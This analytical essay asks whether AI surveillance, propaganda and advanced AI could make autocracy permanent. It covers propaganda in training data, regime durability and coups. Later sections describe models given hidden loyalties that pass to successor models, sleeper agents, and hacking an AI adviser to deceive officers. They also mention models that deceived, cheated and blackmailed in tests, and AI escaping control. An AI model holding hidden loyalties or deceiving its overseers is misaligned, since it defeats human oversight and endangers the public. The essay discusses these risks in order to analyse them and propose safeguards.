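Some propaganda now seems to be aimed mainly at software. The pro-Russian "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that have few human visitors and are awkward to use. Schroeder and colleagues think it exists largely to feed the programs that collect text for training language models. If enough copies end up in the training data, a chatbot may repeat the network's stories to people who would never have visited its websites.

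Chatbots can pick up official views without any such plan. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, reports six studies of how this happens with Chinese state media. The researchers began with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts and 198,872 articles from a Communist Party study app. They then searched for close copies of this text in CulturaX, a free collection of web pages for training language models.

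Over 3.1 million of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, or 1.64%, shared long passages with the official articles. That was about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The proportion was much higher on sensitive subjects, at almost 24% among documents that mentioned certain leaders and institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites. In the rest, other people had copied or quoted the articles, so a developer could not remove those documents just by blocking official sites.

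Companies do not publish the training data of their commercial models, so the researchers tested what the models had memorised. They gave the models the first half of distinctive 20-word phrases from Chinese state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data.

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving the free model Llama 2 further training on different kinds of Chinese documents. After it was trained on 6,400 government-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news on the same subjects had a weaker effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but the model trained on scripted news answered no and referred to China's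 "people's democracy".

Commercial models showed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5 gave more favourable answers to political questions about China in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language, models' answers were more favourable to governments with more control over their media when the question was in that country's language. Waight and colleagues repeated three of the studies, including the 37-country study, with the newest models available when the article came out.

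The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, and people who write in different languages may hold different opinions for reasons unrelated to state control. The evidence from training Llama 2 is stronger but comes from a small, old model. None of the six studies measured whether readers changed their minds. Waight and colleagues believe the influence so far has been largely accidental, but that governments now have a reason to seek it.

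Developers can resist propaganda by filtering it out of a model's training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes doing this with Russian state propaganda for a model of European languages, and reports no known precedent. But filtering cannot restore opinions that people were afraid to publish. Russia's restrictions on "LGBT propaganda" have made it dangerous to disagree with the state on that subject, so the remaining Russian-language text disproportionately repeats the official view.

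### Attention, trust and competition

Many political scientists think that fears about AI propaganda are exaggerated. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect that most people will still read little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve. On this view, false stories were already abundant and easy to produce, most of them went unnoticed, and making them easier to produce doesn't give people more time to read them.

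Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that a message's effect on a population depends on both how far it moves each person and how many people receive it. A chatbot that moves 1% of the population by 13 points changes average opinion by 0.13 points, while a television bulletin that moves half the population by one point changes it by 0.5 points, almost four times as much.

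Distrust and competition also limit the effect. People tend to reject claims from sources they dislike, and in a democracy a rival party can reply with its own AI. But distrust of machines may offer little protection. Research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive.

These arguments are strongest in countries with a free press and competing parties. An autocracy can ban the parties, close the newspapers, block foreign websites and control the chatbots that people consult. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so the owner of a popular one already has an audience. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that China's rules for generative AI extend its censorship system to language models and require companies to restrict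 politically sensitive content. Nyhan and colleagues accept part of this reply, and name state control over AI development as one of the areas where the political effects are likely to be greatest.

Some evidence on what happens when a government blocks competing sources of information comes from an experiment published in 2019. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet. Access alone made almost no difference, because few students used it to read sensitive news. When the researchers also encouraged some of them to visit foreign news sites for a few months, many kept reading afterwards, and their knowledge and political attitudes changed for the rest of the 18-month study. Both censorship and the students' own lack of curiosity had shaped what they believed. An AI assistant that never raised forbidden subjects could have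 the same effect on people who didn't think to ask about them.

Even a government with a media monopoly cannot guarantee that people will believe its messages. Maja Adena and colleagues found in 2015 that Nazi radio increased hostility to Jews most in parts of Germany with a long history of antisemitism, and reduced it in places where antisemitism had historically been low. Years of official messages about the success of zero-Covid did not stop the Chinese protests of November 2022, when people could judge the policy from their own experience of lockdown.

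A state-owned assistant also has to be useful enough for people to choose it. If its answers are evasive, some may switch to a foreign model or to a free one on their own computer. A government can block foreign models and punish people for running free ones, but the people who bother to look for another assistant are probably also the ones it most wants to influence.

Premise 3 is therefore most plausible where a government already controls the media. Such a government can affect what people know, what they talk about and how many allies they think they have. AI makes this cheaper and extends it to private conversations. But there is much better evidence that governments try to distract people and isolate dissenters than that they succeed.

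### Amodei's stronger claim

Amodei's forecast that much more powerful models could essentially brainwash many people goes well beyond premise 3. The experiments do support him on one point. AI can already beat the best available humans, including champion debaters, at changing opinions in a text conversation, so human ability is not the upper limit on persuasion.

When Hackenburg and colleagues combined everything that had worked best in 2025, they estimated an immediate shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had initially disagreed. Those are large effects on opinions about policy, but they are much smaller than a change of ideology, which would involve many opinions at once, along with a person's loyalties and sense of right and wrong. A change of ideology would also have to last, and most of the effect in the 2026 experiments had disappeared within months.

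Making models bigger seems unlikely to close the gap. In the 2025 experiments, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. At that rate, going from 12 points to 50 would take about 24 successive tenfold increases, far beyond anything that could be built. Better training methods raised persuasion faster than size did. A system as capable as the one Amodei describes might discover more such methods, but that forecast depends on a new invention and does not follow from the existing trend.

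His mechanism, an AI agent's long acquaintance with its user, also differs from the one in the experiments. In the trials, personal information added less than half a point, and AI's advantage came from supplying more claims, not from understanding people better. The personal information was mostly a few demographic facts and a short explanation of the person's opinion. A government with someone's messages, movements and medical history would know far more, and might find fears or loyalties that a survey misses.

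In a proper test, researchers would follow people who had relied on one AI assistant for years and find out whether the assistant's owner could turn them against something they cared about. No experiment has come close, and few ethics committees would allow such a test.

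## Whether such control could become permanent

An autocracy would be harder to remove if it used surveillance to find some organisers and propaganda to keep some people quiet. Premise 4 is the much stronger claim that the two together prevent autocracies from ending in any of the ways they have before. Only that claim would justify calling the danger existential.

### Harsh, durable and irreversible rule

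The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who brought the term "existential risk" into use, wrote in 2002 that such a risk threatens either to wipe out intelligent life from Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), lists three such outcomes: extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form".

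Ord sorts such dystopias by how many of the people living in them want them, according to the EA Forum's entry on the subject. Rule by surveillance would be an enforced dystopia, which some people want and impose on the rest. If propaganda worked as well as Amodei fears, it could become a desired dystopia, in which most people support the system that harms them. Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that a lasting state of this kind may sound technologically impossible for now, but that not much would need to change.

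An existential catastrophe does not have to last for millions of years or be impossible to escape. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* quotes a passage in which Ord counts a tyranny as an existential catastrophe if it lasts until something else destroys humanity, or if it leaves humanity more likely to collapse than to recover. He calls it "a dark age" if it ends and humanity's chances are as good as before.

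People living under such a regime could not apply this test, because they would not know how it would end. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves discusses whether to define these catastrophes by how things turn out or by the prospects at the time. On the second approach, a regime could count as an existential catastrophe even if it later fell by luck.

A harsh regime may not last, and one that lasts may still be reversible. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in less than four years before Vietnam's army drove them out. North Korea's government has been both harsh and durable, lasting since 1948 under three generations of one family. Nobody can identify an irreversible regime, because those still in power may yet fall.

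### Caplan on what ended totalitarian regimes

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan says he thinks the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last mostly because the world was lucky, rather than because they had an inherent weakness. By totalitarian he means a government that tries to remake how people think and behave, as Stalin's, Hitler's and Mao's did.

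Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and fell only because he lost a war he had started. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Communist rule was very secure while their disastrous policies starved millions of people. Reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good, because the leaders changed. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised Chinese farming, and Gorbachev lost control of his moderate reforms. Caplan believes the Soviet leadership could have prevented this by considering only hardliners for the top job, and that Mao could have had Deng killed.

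On his account, these successors softened mainly because freer and richer countries existed alongside their own. Senior officials, who were especially likely to see those countries for themselves, lost faith in their own system. A regime can cut off contact, as communist Albania and North Korea did, but it then stops learning from the rest of the world. After a few generations it may be so weak that other countries could remove it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because there would be no better country for its officials to see and no rivals for it to fall behind.

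Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarianism last longer. After Stalin's death, the Soviet Union kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The real threat to the regime came from "closet sceptics within the party", whom cameras would not expose. He worries more about brain scans that could identify these sceptics, drugs or genetic selection that could make people docile, and medicine that could keep a dictator alive for centuries. 80,000 Hours adds that machine learning might improve lie detectors, which a regime could use to hire only true believers.

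Caplan wrote before language models existed. A party could now have software read an official's private messages for thirty years before considering him for high office, which would be more likely to reveal a sceptic than watching him on camera. But Gorbachev's most important patron was Yuri Andropov, who had run the KGB for fifteen years and could have learned almost anything about a rising official. Gorbachev may have had little to hide at the time. His full intentions in 1985 are still unclear, and screening cannot detect opinions that a candidate has not yet formed.

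Caplan, who admits that his numbers involve guesswork, gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 more. His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. If those were the only two possibilities, his numbers would imply about a one-in-five chance of world government. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower, because most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would eventually end. Part of this disagreement arises because Caplan is estimating the chance of a regime that lasts 1,000 years, not one that lasts forever.

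### The ways autocracies end

Most autocracies have never tried to remake human nature, and Caplan notes that these ordinary dictatorships have been quite durable. Their leaders have been less durable, and insiders removed most of those in Svolik's count.

A leader's fall often leaves the regime in place, so *Autocratic Breakdown* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) covers the collapse of whole regimes between 1946 and 2010 and records whether a democracy or another autocracy followed. In Iran, for example, the 1979 revolution ended the shah's regime, but a new autocracy soon replaced it.

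| Way out | Does surveillance close it? | Does propaganda close it? | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup | Partly. Plotters find it harder to recruit one another. | Hardly. Plotters know the ruler and the government at first hand. | The guards and the people who run the surveillance |
| Elite defection | Partly. The ruler can punish individuals who waver. | Partly. Each official may think the others are loyal. | A crisis in which many refuse orders at once |
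| Succession | No. It can only help to screen the candidates. | Partly. It can make an heir look legitimate. | The heir's own opinions, and fights between rivals |
| Revolt | Partly. It works best against people who plan ahead. | Partly. It can hide news and isolate dissenters. | Sudden anger that many people share |
| Foreign defeat | No | No | Invasion, unless nuclear weapons deter it |
| Economic failure | No. Fear may even hide the warning signs. | Partly. It can blame foreigners or saboteurs. | A government that cannot pay its soldiers and police |
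| Negotiated reform | Indirectly. Rulers feel less need to make concessions. | Indirectly, for the same reason | A ruler who chooses to reform anyway |

Elite defection is hard to prevent because punishment works only when few people defect. A soldier who deserts alone will probably go to prison, but if his whole battalion and the military police desert too, nobody is left to arrest him.

Svolik describes how Syria's president Hafez al-Assad spent his last years removing potential challengers to his son Bashar, an eye doctor who inherited the presidency in 2000. When protests spread in 2011, Bashar's government arrested activists and fired on demonstrators. It survived a long civil war with help from Russia and Iran. In late 2024 rebels began a new offensive, soldiers abandoned their positions, and the government fell within two weeks. The Assads had ruled for 54 years, but their several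 secret police agencies could not make the army fight.

Economic failure is less dangerous to rulers than it seems. A famine killed hundreds of thousands of North Koreans in the 1990s, but Kim Jong Il stayed in power. Failure threatens a ruler more directly when he can no longer pay the people who protect him.

Surveillance may make the remaining dangers worse. Caplan points out that people in totalitarian states are afraid to pass on bad news, because warning of a disaster sounds like disloyalty. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A ruler whose surveillance makes his advisers more afraid may avoid a coup but blunder into a war. Nuclear weapons would offer some protection from the consequences, so an autocracy with both nuclear weapons and effective surveillance has less to fear than one with either alone.

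Surveillance also cannot stop a ruler from changing his mind. Chiang Ching-kuo, who had run Taiwan's secret police before becoming president, ended 38 years of martial law in 1987, and Taiwan became a democracy over the following decade. Surveillance could still make such decisions rarer. Officials who can identify their opponents may feel less need to satisfy everyone else, as Xu found with welfare spending in China.

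### Who watches the officers

Since insiders remove most dictators, a ruler has more to gain from watching his generals than the public. A coup usually needs several people who command troops, and each plotter has to reveal something to the next before knowing whether that person will join or report him. These conversations are more dangerous when the ruler reads officers' messages and tracks their phones.

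Plotters among officers are also easier to find than organisers in a whole population. Suppose ten of a country's 2,000 senior officers are planning a coup, and the government has the 99% accurate test from the earlier example. The test would flag all or nearly all of the ten, along with about 20 loyal officers. About a third of the suspects would be guilty, compared with 1% in the search for organisers.

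The assumed accuracy is optimistic, though. Few coups have happened in any one country for software to learn from, and officers who know that the ruler is watching can leave their phones behind and talk outdoors. Wrongly suspecting a loyal general is also more dangerous than wrongly suspecting an ordinary citizen, who can do little about it, because a general who learns that he is under suspicion has troops and a good reason to act before the ruler does.

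The ruler also depends on the people who run the surveillance system. Svolik explains that dictators who rely on soldiers for repression face a problem, because the weapons and organisation that defeat the opposition can also defeat the government. Soldiers who know that the ruler needs them can demand money, independence and influence over policy. The head of surveillance has similar leverage, because he knows which generals are discontented and can either report them or recruit them.

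Security chiefs have turned on their rulers several times:

- In 1964 the head of the KGB, Vladimir Semichastny, helped Khrushchev's colleagues remove him.
- In 1979 the director of South Korea's intelligence agency shot President Park Chung-hee dead at dinner.
- In 1987 Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who had made his career in military intelligence and internal security, deposed Tunisia's president and took his place.
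- In 2023 Brice Oligui Nguema, the commander of Gabon's Republican Guard, overthrew President Ali Bongo, whose family had ruled for more than half a century. Oligui Nguema had previously run the guard's intelligence service.

Four cases are too few to show how often this happens, and rulers have often kept their watchers under control. Stalin had two successive secret police chiefs shot, though neither had moved against him. Many rulers set up several agencies to spy on one another. According to Svolik, Ben Ali kept his army small and poorly equipped so that it could not overthrow him as he had overthrown his predecessor. The army never did, but it also did not save him from the 2011 uprising.

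AI would reduce the number of people needed for surveillance. The Stasi had 91,000 staff, while a few hundred engineers and analysts might be able to run a system that reads every officer's messages. The ruler would have fewer people to fear and could receive reports that no minister had edited. But each of those engineers would have more power than a Stasi officer did. An engineer who can change what the software looks for can remove his own name from the results or add a rival's. A ruler who cannot check the code himself would have to trust another engineer to do it.

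If the system worked, it would strengthen the ruler against his own allies. Svolik argues that only the threat of rebellion makes a dictator keep his promises to the people he governs with. Under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, China's leaders followed rules about consultation and terms of office because the factions were evenly balanced. In 2018 Xi Jinping abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. A leader who can watch his colleagues while they cannot watch him might find it easier to break such rules.

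Leaders who have gained this much power rarely fall to their inner circle, but they still lose office in other ways. Svolik cites Saddam Hussein, who fell to a foreign invasion, Muammar Qaddafi, who fell to an uprising, and Stalin, who died after a stroke. A ruler protected from coups could therefore face these other dangers for longer. Preventing coups could also make the succession more violent, since a ruler who has removed every rival and broken every rule leaves no accepted way to replace him.

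Even a successful coup may do little for the public, because the new ruler takes over the cameras, files and software and has the same reasons to use them.

### How long a regime would last

Suppose a regime has the same chance *q* of ending every year. Its chance of surviving for *t* years is then (1 − *q*)^*t*. Its median life, by which time half of all such regimes would have ended, is ln 2 / −ln(1 − *q*). These yearly chances are illustrations, not estimates:

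| Chance of ending each year | Median life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 13% | About 1 in 600 million |
| 0.1% | 690 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 6,900 years | 99% | 90% |

A regime would have to become very safe to last for a thousand years. Suppose the 2% yearly chance of falling is divided among the dangers in the same proportions as the falls in Svolik's count. Insiders accounted for 68% of those falls, so if surveillance prevented every coup by insiders, the yearly chance would drop to about 0.65% and the median life would rise to 107 years. If the government also prevented every uprising and never gave in to pressure to democratise, only assassination and foreign intervention, which caused about 12% of the falls, would remain, and the median life would still be only about 290 years.

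This calculation is rough because Svolik counted leaders rather than regimes, and preventing one kind of fall may make another more likely. But it shows why surveillance could greatly prolong a dictatorship without making it permanent. Once a government has dealt with the largest dangers, how long it lasts depends on the smaller ones it cannot control.

If a regime's risk of falling stayed at even 0.1% a year, it would be certain to fall eventually. It would have a real chance of lasting forever only if that risk kept shrinking fast enough. For instance, if the risk started at 2% a year and halved every ten years, about two-thirds of such regimes would never fall.

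Real risks follow neither pattern, because they jump when a leader dies or a war goes badly. Svolik suggests that new leaders may be more vulnerable because they lack experience or a firm hold on power. A regime might be almost perfectly safe for thirty years and then in great danger for a month. Changes in technology also affect the risk. Ord expects AI to help governments detect dissent, but he notes that the internet and encrypted messages have given rebels new tools. A risk measured in 2026 may therefore not stay the same for 690 years.

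By Ord's definition, a tyranny could also be an existential catastrophe if it lasted only until another disaster destroyed humanity. Suppose a world government had a 0.1% chance of falling each year, and humanity had the same chance of dying out from some other cause. The chance that the government would still be in power when humanity died out would be about 50%. It would be higher if Caplan is right that totalitarian governments are bad at noticing disasters in advance.

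### One world regime or several

Oppression in one country is not existential in scale if other countries remain free and able to prosper. The route to worldwide oppression that Caplan fears most is gradual and peaceful. Countries might merge into larger unions, as European countries have partly done, or create a common authority to deal with pandemics or climate change. If this led to a democratic world government, that government could later become totalitarian, with no free country left outside it. Bostrom suggested to Caplan in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect better against totalitarianism than the present system of separate states.

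Bostrom and Caplan also disagreed about whether one country could conquer the rest. Bostrom thought a country might do so with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology. Caplan replied that modern communications would prevent it from keeping the breakthrough to itself for long enough. Amodei is less confident of this, because each generation of AI can help build the next, so the country that is ahead might keep extending its lead.

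Amodei also thinks that oppression could last without a single winner. Several powers with equally good AI might be unable to defeat one another, while each represses its own people. Caplan similarly thinks that a few totalitarian blocs could be stable if they covered the whole world. Their officials could travel freely because they would find the same poverty everywhere, and each bloc would only have to keep up with rivals that were stagnating too. He adds Orwell's argument from *Nineteen Eighty-Four* that a permanent foreign enemy would help each government keep its followers enthusiastic.

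In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world. He considers it plausible, though not inevitable, that disinformation, concentrated power and other harms from AI could together cause an existential catastrophe.

Several blocs would be less secure than one world government. If each of three blocs had a 0.1% chance of ending every year, independently of the others, the median time until the first one fell would be about 230 years, a third of the median for a single regime. If a freer government replaced it, people in the other two would have an example to follow. But a neighbouring bloc might conquer it first, which would bring the world closer to a single regime.

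At present, any closed regime faces competition from outside. It can fall behind in technology and weapons, its people can see or hear that others live better, and its opponents can organise abroad. Of Caplan's two examples of closed countries, Albania's communist government collapsed soon after those in the rest of eastern Europe, while North Korea's has survived for decades beside a much richer South Korea, with Chinese support and, since 2006, nuclear weapons. The North Korean government also seems to fear comparison with the South, since a 2020 law allows the death penalty for distributing large amounts of South Korean entertainment.

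Foreign examples do less to undermine an autocracy that makes its people richer. Caplan says many authoritarian governments can allow enough foreign contact to keep up with other countries, because what their citizens learn is only mildly discouraging. China has sent millions of students abroad and imported much foreign technology, and the Communist Party still rules. AI could make such partial openness easier. An AI assistant could translate a foreign engineering paper for a factory but refuse to discuss elections in the country the paper came from.

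Senior officials would still learn about the outside world despite filtering, because they travel and negotiate with foreigners, and Caplan thinks their loss of faith matters most. Filtering would also leave foreign countries unchanged. Amodei's rival blocs could cover the world only if every remaining democracy abandoned free government or lost a war, and a ruler whom no one at home could remove would still need some way to bring that about.

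## Surveillance and propaganda compared with more advanced AI

Surveillance and propaganda leave a ruler dependent on soldiers, police and workers, any of whom may refuse to obey. Advanced AI could end that dependence by doing their jobs. According to premise 5, present tools are already enough to concentrate power. Some writers agree, and think the urgent danger comes from systems that governments already own. Others think a machine army would be far more dangerous than any camera network, and a few expect each danger to make the other worse.

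### Turnkey tyranny

In June 2013 Edward Snowden told the Guardian that only policy restrained American surveillance, and that policy would change. Popik's *Turnkey Tyranny* quotes his prediction that a new leader would cite a crisis or unexpected threat and "flip the switch", leaving people no way to resist. Snowden borrowed the word "turnkey" from products that a buyer can use at once. In 2012 a former NSA official had held his thumb and forefinger close together and told Wired, "We are, like, that far from a turnkey totalitarian state". EFF (2012), an American digital rights group, quoted him in an article about the $2 billion data centre that the agency was building in Utah.

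The argument depends on who builds the surveillance system and when. A tyrant who has to build a secret police after taking office needs years, and opponents can see it coming. If an earlier government built a surveillance system to catch terrorists or fare dodgers, the tyrant has it on his first day. Dutch officials recorded residents' religion in population registers before the Second World War, with no plan to harm anyone. The German occupiers used the registers to find Jews, and about three-quarters of the country's Jews died in the Holocaust, compared with about a quarter in France. Historians give several reasons for the difference, including the completeness of the Dutch registers.

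A recent American plan for AI surveillance required only a change of government. The State Department has asked most visa applicants for their social media names since 2019. In March 2025, about six weeks after President Trump returned to office, Axios reported a new programme, "Catch and Revoke". According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, it would use AI to help review the accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. A government can cancel a foreigner's permission to stay much more easily than it can imprison a citizen.

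The tyranny Snowden warned of had not arrived when Ball wrote in August 2026. Ball attributes this to the NSA's inability to analyse all its data, and he thinks language models have removed that protection. He also points out that most criticism of mass surveillance has assumed it would not work as intended. Critics who object that the software will mistake a joke for a threat will need a different argument once it can reliably tell the two apart.

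People also have fewer moral objections to arresting organisers before a protest than to shooting protesters. A soldier who would refuse to fire on a crowd may see nothing wrong with three police officers arresting a schoolteacher on a warrant.

Some penalties don't need an officer at the scene. *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* describes near-future systems that would detect someone littering or jaywalking, identify the person and issue a fine immediately. A government could cancel a visa or freeze a bank account in much the same way. In February 2022 Canada's government used emergency powers to make banks freeze more than 200 accounts linked to truckers' protests. It needed the banks to do this, but not AI or soldiers. The freezes soon ended, and in 2024 a federal court ruled that the government's use of those powers was unreasonable.

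Ball goes too far when he writes that the tools in his scenario would make peaceful protests like those in Minneapolis impossible. The Chinese protests of November 2022 took place under heavier surveillance than any American city has. His argument better supports a warning that a government could do serious harm with present tools than a claim that nobody could stop it.

### Replacing soldiers and officials

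The philosopher Hannah Arendt thought that no government could rest on violence alone. In a passage from *On Violence*, reprinted in Amor Mundi's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), she observes that even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers. She thought only robot soldiers could change this, because they might let one man with a push button destroy anyone he liked. Amodei has since warned that one leader could command an army of 10 million drones, according to Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10 million drone*.

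A dictator usually prefers loyal officials to able ones, because an able general is also better at organising a coup. As a result, the state is badly run. Hegemon's newsletter essay *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* explains that AI could ease this problem by monitoring officials or replacing them.

Officials monitored by AI can still resist the monitoring. China's Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. If AI had replaced those officials, there would have been no one in their posts to oppose the system.

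Some governments are discussing replacing officials with AI. Russia's digital development minister has claimed that AI could replace half of the country's officials or slightly more, and the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates has announced that AI agents will take over half of federal government operations within two years. Neither statement is evidence that a state can run this way. Hegemon predicts that such systems will need a small staff of engineers and data scientists for the foreseeable future, so the ruler would still have reason to fear those staff.

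### AI-enabled coups

The most detailed case for fearing advanced AI is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. No such AI existed in 2025, but Forethought reports that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years. The paper identifies three risk factors: AI that is loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems.

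AI could become loyal to one leader without anyone planning a coup. Suppose a country fears war and buys robot soldiers in a hurry. The developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first when the two conflict. The head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so training the robots to obey that person sounds reasonable. Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operators judge whether those instructions are legal. If robots replace the operators, the robots have to be able to refuse illegal orders, and generals may not want weapons that can refuse.

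The head of an AI company is the person most likely to give AI models hidden loyalties. He could replace his engineers with obedient AI and tell it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would pass the loyalty on to the models they helped build, until one of them was designing or controlling weapons. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. In 2025 such deception was still basic and easy to detect, but inspectors might miss more sophisticated deception if the company had much better AI than they did.

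Exclusive access means a few people have far more capable AI than anyone else. As training becomes more expensive, fewer companies can afford it, and AI that speeds up AI research could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. The most dangerous capabilities would probably stay secret for safety reasons. Researchers at AI companies currently need access to the best models to do their jobs. If AI took over the research, only a few executives or officials might still have access, and fewer people could report how they used the models.

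Forethought describes four ways to seize power with military AI, and a fifth that does not need it:

1. A head of state orders military robots to take the capital, and they obey because their designers gave his orders too much weight.
2. The developer of the robots activates a hidden loyalty.
3. Someone with vastly superior hacking tools disables some of the robots and takes control of others. If one company's AI designed most of them, they may all have the same flaws.
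4. An official or a company secretly builds a new force in automated factories, where there are no workers to raise the alarm.
5. A politician or group of officers uses AI to plan an ordinary coup, or to remove the checks on an elected leader one at a time.

As an example of the fifth, plotters could hack an AI adviser that most officers use and make it tell them all at once that the coup had broad support and had already succeeded. Officers who believed this would have little reason to resist. In each case the plotters might need only part of the armed forces, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest did not intervene.

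*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that hacking, unlike other attacks on an army, gives the attacker control of the weapons instead of just destroying them. It also considers an extreme case in which almost all global power ends up with one country, one company or even one person.

The proposed safeguards would make each of these routes harder. AI developers would train their systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass security or insert a hidden loyalty. Independent auditors would check the models, training data and code for hidden loyalties, and security rules would apply even to the most senior executives. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no one person could command enough of it to stage a coup. They could give each junior officer a small group of robots, or require several people to approve large operations.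 More tentatively, Forethought suggests forbidding autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens and giving each weapon an off-switch that does not depend on its AI.

A leader who wanted to seize power could remove many of these safeguards first. Forethought accepts this, but expects that other powerful people would resist, and that some leaders would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Sharing dangerous capabilities widely enough to prevent a coup could also let terrorists obtain them. Forethought therefore recommends sharing the most dangerous capabilities with auditors and several branches of government rather than with the public.

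Forethought's scenarios are not forecasts, and it assigns them no probabilities. The least certain part is how completely machines will replace people. The claim that a coup becomes easier when fewer people have to cooperate is much harder to dispute.

### Workers' bargaining power

Rulers depend on workers as well as soldiers. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor, and the regular army would not fight them. The elected government fled and supported a general strike. Trains, electricity and water stopped, and senior civil servants refused to work for Kapp. The strikers were outgunned, but Kapp could not run the country without their labor, and he gave up after less than a week.

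If machines could run the trains and power stations, such a strike would achieve little. Forethought expects AI to weaken workers long before that, by making the state less dependent on taxing them. Governments funded by oil are often less attentive to their citizens than governments that need to tax them, a pattern economists call the resource curse. A state that took most of its revenue from a few AI companies could become similarly indifferent to whether its people were educated, healthy or employed.

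Oil has not had this effect everywhere. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and remained one. Citizens who can vote and sue before the money arrives may be able to keep control of it. Partial automation could also give some workers more power, because a strike by a few hundred data-centre technicians might do as much damage as a strike by 100,000 clerks does now. This leverage would last only until machines could do the technicians' jobs too.

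AI might also escape human control, which would take power from people without giving it to any ruler. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's statement that some experts think sufficiently capable systems may be difficult to control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden takeover by AI to Chile's 1973 military coup, which the elected president could do little to prevent, although humans carried out all of it. People might instead lose control gradually, as companies and governments came to need them less and stopped serving their interests. Amodei rejects the claim that AI will inevitably seek power, but he thinks loss of control is a real risk because models have already deceived, cheated and blackmailed in tests. Forethought warns that anyone planning a coup is also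 at risk, because a system with hidden aims might help him into office and then remove him.

### How each danger could feed the other

An elected leader could use today's AI surveillance and propaganda to reduce resistance to a robot army. Surveillance would identify the officers, judges and legislators most likely to object, and propaganda would present the robots as protection against a foreign enemy. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state uses AI to win elections, monitor the public and selectively prosecute opponents, until he can dissolve the legislature without meaningful opposition. The scenario involves no robots, but its AI is much more capable than today's.

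More advanced AI could in turn make surveillance more useful. A government with too few police can do little with a list of dissidents, but it could use a drone to follow each person on it. Advanced AI could also make data that governments collected years earlier useful in new ways. Bales points out that because AI can infer things about people, governments and companies have a reason to collect more data, both to train the software and for it to analyze.

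In Bales's model, harms from AI such as surveillance and unemployment do much more damage together than separately. For example, people who had lost their jobs to AI would have less economic power to resist a government that was also watching them. Bales assumes that change will be slow enough for people to respond, so his model describes a gradual loss of freedom, while Forethought's most dramatic scenarios depend on very rapid progress.

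Neither Bales nor Forethought can measure how strongly these dangers reinforce each other. The dangers could also interfere with each other. If surveillance alarms officers and officials early enough, they may block the machines that would replace them, much as Chinese officials pushed back against Zero Trust.

### Four questions

The table compares present tools with the advanced AI that Forethought and Amodei describe.

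| Question | Present surveillance and propaganda | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Can it seize power or only keep it? | Mostly keep it, though it can help an elected leader escape the limits on his office | Both, if it controls enough weapons |
| Whose cooperation does it still need? | Police, soldiers, technicians, data companies and most workers | A few engineers, and people to supply power, chips and repairs until machines can |
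| How soon could it happen? | Now | In one to ten years if Amodei's early date or the forecasts Forethought cites are right, but possibly much later |
| Can it be undone? | Yes, if enough people refuse to cooperate | Perhaps only by foreign powers, hackers, technical failure or the ruler's own choice |

Present AI tools might help with a coup by deceiving soldiers. In February 1981 Spanish officers held the parliament hostage, and King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform to order the army to uphold the constitution. The coup collapsed the next day. Plotters could now fake a broadcast of the king supporting them, and it might need to fool the garrisons for only a few hours. They would still need troops of their own to hold the parliament in the meantime.

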